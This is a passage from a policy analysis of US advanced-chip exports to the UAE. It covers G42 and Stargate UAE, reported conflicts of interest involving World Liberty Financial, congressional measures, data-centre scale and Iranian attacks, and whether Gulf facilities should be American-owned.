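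UAE officials cited the precedent of India, which gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. But India had joined three of the four international export-control groups by the time BIS moved it to A:5 in 2018, while the UAE, as Warren complains, belongs to none. Saudi Arabia could now reasonably argue that military help and large investment pledges are enough to qualify for better treatment. BIS could limit the damage by using another list of named recipients, with end dates, and by asking for security commitments before it grants the status. If it grants Humain the same terms as G42 without taking these steps, it will give up its leverage with Saudi Arabia as it did with the UAE.

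### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

Some critics think the United States got little because the real payment went to the president's family. In January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration, investors tied to the UAE bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons had helped to found. They reportedly paid $500 million, and Sheikh Tahnoon was involved in the purchase, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*. The public didn't learn of the stake until the Wall Street Journal reported it a year later. In a speech published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026), Warren said that a first payment of $187 million was reportedly meant for Trump family companies, and another $31 million for entities connected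 to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy.

MGX brought World Liberty further business. It used the company's stablecoin, USD1, for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* reported. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, here one dollar. The issuer can invest the dollars it takes in and keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

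The White House denies any connection with the chips. A spokeswoman said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there were "no conflicts of interest". The White House counsel, David Warrington, said the president had no involvement in business deals that would bear on his official duties. World Liberty's spokesman called the alleged link "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the sale. A person close to Witkoff told the Inquirer that Witkoff did not negotiate over G42, though officials briefed him on the talks.

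The order of events is well documented. Sheikh Tahnoon's side bought the stake in January 2025, the two governments announced the chip framework in May, G42 got its first approval in November, and the July 2026 rule favoured both companies linked to him. No public document or witness shows that anyone offered chips in exchange for the investment, and most of these decisions have other possible explanations. The administration wanted to sell chips to the Gulf generally, and in November it approved the same number of chips for G42 and Humain, which has no part in the World Liberty allegations. The war could explain why the UAE then moved ahead. The promise to treat MGX's applications favourably is harder to explain. MGX invests in data centres, so there may be an ordinary reason, but BIS did not give one.

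Helberg rejected the charge at the February hearing. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, when Washington wanted to export the chips anyway. This fairly answers the claim that the investment bought the whole policy, but the investment could still have affected the timing or the terms, which are what the dispute over leverage is about. Even if there was no bribery, there is a plain conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, whatever the White House says. The president's family took a large sum from an official of a foreign government that was seeking favours from his administration, and a trust run by his children does not remove that interest.

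### What Congress has done

In February 2026 Warren and three other Democratic senators, Chris Van Hollen, Andy Kim and Elissa Slotkin, asked the Senate to pass S. Res. 598. It would condemn the decision to let the UAE have advanced chips and call on Trump to reverse it. Such a resolution states the Senate's opinion but has no legal force, so passing it would not revoke any licences.

When Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, Kamlager-Dove asked him whether he or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. Kessler said that he had not, but did not answer for Lutnick. She and Meeks then put the question to Lutnick in a letter of 19 August, released by her office. They also asked whether the White House had requested the UAE's promotion and whether the State, Energy and Defense Departments had signed off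 on it, and they requested the records behind the decision, including any dissent. Lutnick's answers could do a lot to distinguish coincidence from influence, but no reply has come to light three months after their deadline.

The letter makes the change look more drastic than it was by mistakenly stating that countries in D:3 and D:4 are subject to American arms embargoes. Countries under those embargoes are in D:5, which did not include the UAE. The United States had even named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024. The move to A:5 was still a large promotion, but BIS did not lift an arms embargo to make it.

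Legislation could restore some of what the rule gave away. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) lists three bills that Warren has sponsored with Republicans:

- **The GAIN AI Act** would require companies to offer advanced chips to American businesses before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern", among which Warren counts the UAE. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text.
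- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for advanced chips, such as a way to check their location. This would do most to replace the reporting lost with G42's licences, though it would not reveal who was renting the chips.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** is aimed at keeping chips from China's military and surveillance agencies, so it bears on the UAE less directly.

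All three were still proposals when Warren listed them in July. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The members elected in November 2026 take their seats on the same day, so the elections had not yet changed who runs the committees by early December. Just Security had predicted closer scrutiny of the Gulf deals if Congress changed hands. The majority chooses the committee chairs, who can usually issue subpoenas, while Kamlager-Dove and Meeks could only ask Lutnick to reply. Any new majority would have about three months to hold hearings before G42's approval expires.

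## Should frontier-scale data centres be built in the Gulf on American technology?

Some critics would not want so much computing power in Abu Dhabi even if no chips or rented computing time ever reached China. They would rather have it in the United States, under American law and out of range of Iranian missiles. The administration answers that the Gulf will build data centres whatever Washington does, so they should run on American technology.

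### How big is the campus?

Just Security's ratio is 350,000 Blackwell chips per gigawatt, so the five-gigawatt campus would need 1.75 million. The reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year would fill about 1.4 gigawatts annually and the whole campus in three and a half years. The Middle East Institute puts a gigawatt at roughly 500,000 chips, so the campus would need 2.5 million and take five years to fill.

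The two estimates may be consistent, because a data centre needs electricity for cooling as well as computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from a research group that studies these sites using satellite images and other evidence, assumes that many sites need 1.4 times the power of their computing hardware. If Just Security's estimate includes cooling, its 35,000 chips would themselves use about 71 megawatts, which works out at 490,000 chips per gigawatt.

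The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the power for computing hardware alone. The figures for the Emirati and Chinese sites come from its pages *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | November 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, US (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, US (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | 0 MW | 1,000 MW in 2028 |
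| Horinger, China (Huawei) | 170 MW | 351 MW in 2028 |

Stargate UAE would therefore be about as big as the largest American sites are now, but smaller than several of them will be by the time it is finished. The full campus would be much bigger. Even if the official 5 gigawatts includes cooling, about 3.6 would be left for the chips, while the largest project Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is due to reach only 2.3. But Epoch counts a project only once construction has started, and four of the five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi are still only planned. Five gigawatts is no longer exceptional for a planned campus, since OpenAI has leased one twice that size (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

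With only its reported share of 100,000 chips a year, G42 would need at least three and a half years to fill Stargate UAE. Epoch expects the site to be full in January 2028. To meet that date, American companies will have to bring their own chips or G42 will have to use the unlimited access it gained in July.

### Objections to building abroad

When the two countries announced the deal, some in Washington worried that American companies would build data centres in the Gulf instead of at home, The Cipher Brief reported. After the July rule, Chris McGuire, who led the Biden White House's policy on chip exports, wrote that it would worsen an "already severe chip shortage" and slow American AI development, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

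McGuire is right if the supply of chips is what limits American AI. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* spells out the assumption that this supply is fixed and that the big American companies can afford all of it. In that case, a chip sold to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for the United States, and Emirati money adds little. If American data centres run short of electricity before they run short of chips, a data centre in the UAE could use chips that would otherwise have to wait for power.

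Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. The reported Emirati ceiling would be about 8.5% of that, and G42's own share less than 2%. American companies would use most of the chips sent to the UAE. OpenAI is the anchor tenant of Stargate UAE, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* expected Microsoft and the other hyperscalers to be first in line, giving the United States a "deeper cushion" against its shortage of compute. When OpenAI rents chips in Abu Dhabi, an American company still gets the computing power, though the jobs and the tax revenue go elsewhere. McGuire's complaint applies most strongly to the chips that Emirati companies would use themselves.

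Delaying exports of the newest chips would have been an easy way to address part of this criticism. In late 2024 a G42 executive told CSIS researchers that he supported an "N-1" rule, under which Americans would have the newest chips to themselves for, say, six months before anyone could export them. The July rule includes no such delay.

Model weights are harder to protect because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so counting servers will not reveal the theft. A company that wants to serve customers from Abu Dhabi has to load its model onto servers there. Just Security argues that theft may now be harder to prevent because the US government has less visibility and less legal authority in the Gulf.

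The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre. G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards, and they found no evidence to the contrary. But they doubted that commercial standards would stop a determined state, whether the data centre was in the UAE or the United States. If they are right, moving model weights to the United States would not by itself protect them from Chinese hackers.

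Running American models in the Gulf could expose them to G42, which owns the data centre and employs its staff, and so would not have to break in as a foreign hacker would. CSIS notes that G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that carried out hacking and surveillance for the state until a scandal in 2019. G42 told Semafor that it screens its workers and monitors everything that happens inside, which should help against outsiders and rogue employees but offers little protection against G42's own leadership. American companies could limit the danger by keeping their newest models in the United States, though Gulf customers would then get older ones.

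Critics also fear that a foreign government will gain leverage over American AI companies. McGuire expects the UAE to become "the first real competitor to the United States and its hyperscalers", and Emiratis are open about the ambition. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a future export. An Emirati writer in the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips* says his country wants its whole region to rent compute there.

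A company that gets its servers, customers and capital from one government will find it hard to refuse that government a favour, and OpenAI could end up in that position. In November 2026 it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The UAE's influence over OpenAI looks weak for now, because Stargate UAE would have a tenth of the capacity of the campus OpenAI leased in August, and the UAE would need American companies to replace its chips. That influence would grow if the other four gigawatts were built and OpenAI came to rely on them.

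### Energy and speed

Supporters reply that the UAE has plenty of electricity and builds quickly. CSIS cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that in 2030 the country will be able to generate 26.6 gigawatts and will use 21.2. The spare 5.4 gigawatts would be barely enough to run the full campus. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the full campus would need power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The surplus is large enough for Stargate UAE, but the full campus would probably need new power stations, especially for summer afternoons.

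The UAE is good at building power plants. It finished four nuclear reactors in just under 12 years, while the two newest American ones, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took 14 years and produce less than half as much power.

The UAE's lead in data centres is smaller than its reputation suggests. In a model by two of the Just Security contributors, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre before the war took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, promised in October 2024 to build a data centre for Microsoft in Ajman in 15 to 18 months. Epoch now expects it in December 2026, more than two years after the announcement. Construction is not clearly cheaper either. Khazna's chief executive put the cost at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, compared with an American average of $10 million to $11 million.

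Supporters can also point to the promised matching investments. If the UAE makes them, the United States will not lose the construction work. But a matching data centre in Texas would need its own chips, so the investments would not ease a chip shortage and could make one worse.

Some computing has to be in the UAE because Emirati law restricts the export of certain data, such as health records, but that need is modest. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that Stargate UAE alone could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. The campus's other four gigawatts would be for customers abroad, and companies could serve many of them from other countries.

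### What the war with Iran changed

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

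In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

The UAE is reportedly changing its plans. Reuters' sources said the first gigawatt would go ahead with some added protection, and the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The designs include interceptors, jamming equipment and, according to one source, blast-resistant concrete. G42 said work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviews the details. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what it would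 cost.

Spreading the servers across several sites would limit what one missile could destroy, but it would make them less useful for training large models, because chips training a single model exchange data constantly. This may matter little to G42, whose executives told CSIS that most of their planned capacity would run finished models for customers. Dispersal would also weaken the argument that American officials could easily monitor the chips, since they would have to inspect several sites, some of them underground, rather than one large, known campus.

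Epoch's page about the site, updated on 18 November, still showed none of the first 200 megawatts in operation and projected that all of them would be running in December. That projection relies on a satellite image from November 2025, before the war, so it could easily be too optimistic. By early December there was no public report that the servers were running.

War also reduces the expected returns on a data centre in the UAE. They would probably fall below returns in the United States under the assumptions in a Just Security article: a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending each year.

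Epoch estimates that the first 200 megawatts will cost $7.6 billion, or $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts. If the insurance covers the chips too, it costs $19 million a year. A 10% rise in the roughly $1 billion construction cost adds $100 million once. Those are small sums for a project of this size, and the delay turns a two-month lead over the United States into a four-month lag. If the added costs and delay are enough to reverse the comparison, the Emirati advantage was thin before the war. The assumptions also look mild given the reported plans for air defences and underground halls. A lasting peace would remove some of these costs, though investors will remember that Iran hit the data centres.

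### The American AI stack

Sacks and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan made the main strategic argument for the partnership. They wanted other countries to adopt the "American AI stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models sold together. They argued that the Gulf states have the money and the will to build anyway, and will buy from Huawei if Washington refuses to sell. Selling to them, in this view, will make Gulf companies and governments depend on American technology for years. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) makes a similar case, calling the Gulf a "force multiplier" that could help American AI outpace China's in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

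The UAE is serious about building AI data centres. CSIS found broad support for AI among the country's leaders, who wanted the technology to provide 20% of the non-oil economy by 2031. But they cannot build a frontier data centre without chips, and Huawei could not supply nearly enough of them.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment and inferred which chips it held from Huawei's sales. They put its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (one unit is the output of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022), with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would have three times Horinger's capacity.

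Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output, mainly because China lacks the fast memory that these chips need. The reported American ceiling of half a million Blackwell chips is equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s, so Huawei would fall well short of it even if it sent the UAE every AI chip it made that year.

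The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further, saying that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, since a hundred times 880,000 is almost four times what Nvidia will make this year. But nobody expects such an increase, and both sources put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

Huawei could more plausibly pose a smaller threat by supplying tens of thousands of chips to a state telecoms company, perhaps at a low price, and using them to win other business. Microsoft told CSIS that Huawei was exploiting American licensing delays "to the extreme" to win back Emirati officials. This is a good reason to answer Emirati buyers promptly, but it hardly justifies exporting millions of chips. The administration's willingness to sell H200s to China also weakens its own case. The Council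 on Foreign Relations warns that large sales could let Chinese companies build data centres around the world, and these would be a much more serious alternative for the Gulf than Huawei's chips are now.

In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judged the G7 and its partners dominant in chips and cloud services but level with China in AI models. A Gulf company can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, so selling it the hardware does not guarantee that the company will buy the rest of the American stack.

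Microsoft executives told CSIS that they could "lock" the UAE into American technology because switching would be expensive. The CSIS paper is sceptical, since a company with G42's resources can hire engineers to make the switch. G42 has tried to avoid depending on one supplier. It told CSIS that it wanted to "abstract the silicon away", so that customers would not notice which chips they were using, and it has bought from the American companies Cerebras and Qualcomm. These purchases reduce its dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States, because American export controls cover those suppliers too.

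CSIS also doubted how far the UAE had moved away from China. One official said that decoupling "must be done" in AI, but a government strategist called a complete break "anathema". G42's Chinese investments reportedly passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, a transfer that looks more like reorganisation than divestment. The state telecoms company e& was still working with Huawei when it signed a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. All this predates the 2025 partnership, and the UAE may have gone further since. But these examples suggest that access to American chips led to a separation from China within G42 and had much less effect elsewhere in the economy.

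Gulf states can also hedge by investing in European technology. MGX recently increased its commitment to a data centre in Paris whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum-computing firm. Just Security interprets both investments as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. Washington need not worry much about these deals, because they do not help China. But a country locked into American technology would have less reason to make them.

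### Who should own the data centres?

Washington could sell chips for use in the UAE without letting Emirati companies own them. CSIS recommended something similar, saying the United States could support Microsoft-led projects while staying cautious about the UAE's wider ambitions. The ChinaTalk article proposes that the Gulf host many data centres, earn a return on its investment and have compute for local use, without gaining meaningful control of the chips. McGuire would also have much less reason to fear a rival to the hyperscalers if the hyperscalers owned and ran the sites.

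Most of the stack argument still holds under this arrangement. Emirati customers would still use American chips and cloud services, and the arrangement would shut out Huawei just as effectively. Customers would probably depend more on American companies, because Microsoft can close a cloud account, whereas a chip that G42 owns keeps working for years after a quarrel with Washington. The partnership could still reach poorer countries. In Kenya, Microsoft and G42 planned a data centre that G42 and its partners would build to run Microsoft's cloud.

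Insisting on American ownership would hurt the Emirati side of the bargain. The UAE wants to produce compute, and if it could only be a landlord and a customer, it might invest less in America or be slower to provide land and power. Its threat to go elsewhere would not be very convincing, because Huawei has little to sell. The war is a bigger obstacle. American companies will build less in the Gulf if returns are now better at home, while a state-backed company can accept a poor return for the sake of a national goal. Requiring American ownership would therefore probably mean a smaller campus, which is an advantage for anyone who thinks that chips are scarce and the Gulf is dangerous.

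American ownership would not protect a data centre from missiles, and the model weights would still be in a building under Emirati law. The chips' owner and user may also be different companies. Epoch thinks that G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them, while the Foundation for American Innovation describes OpenAI as a co-operator of the site. Stargate UAE would therefore meet a requirement that the chips' user be American, but not a requirement that their owner be American, unless G42 sold them or became an American company. The July rule imposes neither requirement on companies on the approved list, so G42 can fill the site with its own chips and choose its tenants later, subject to the controls on Chinese customers.
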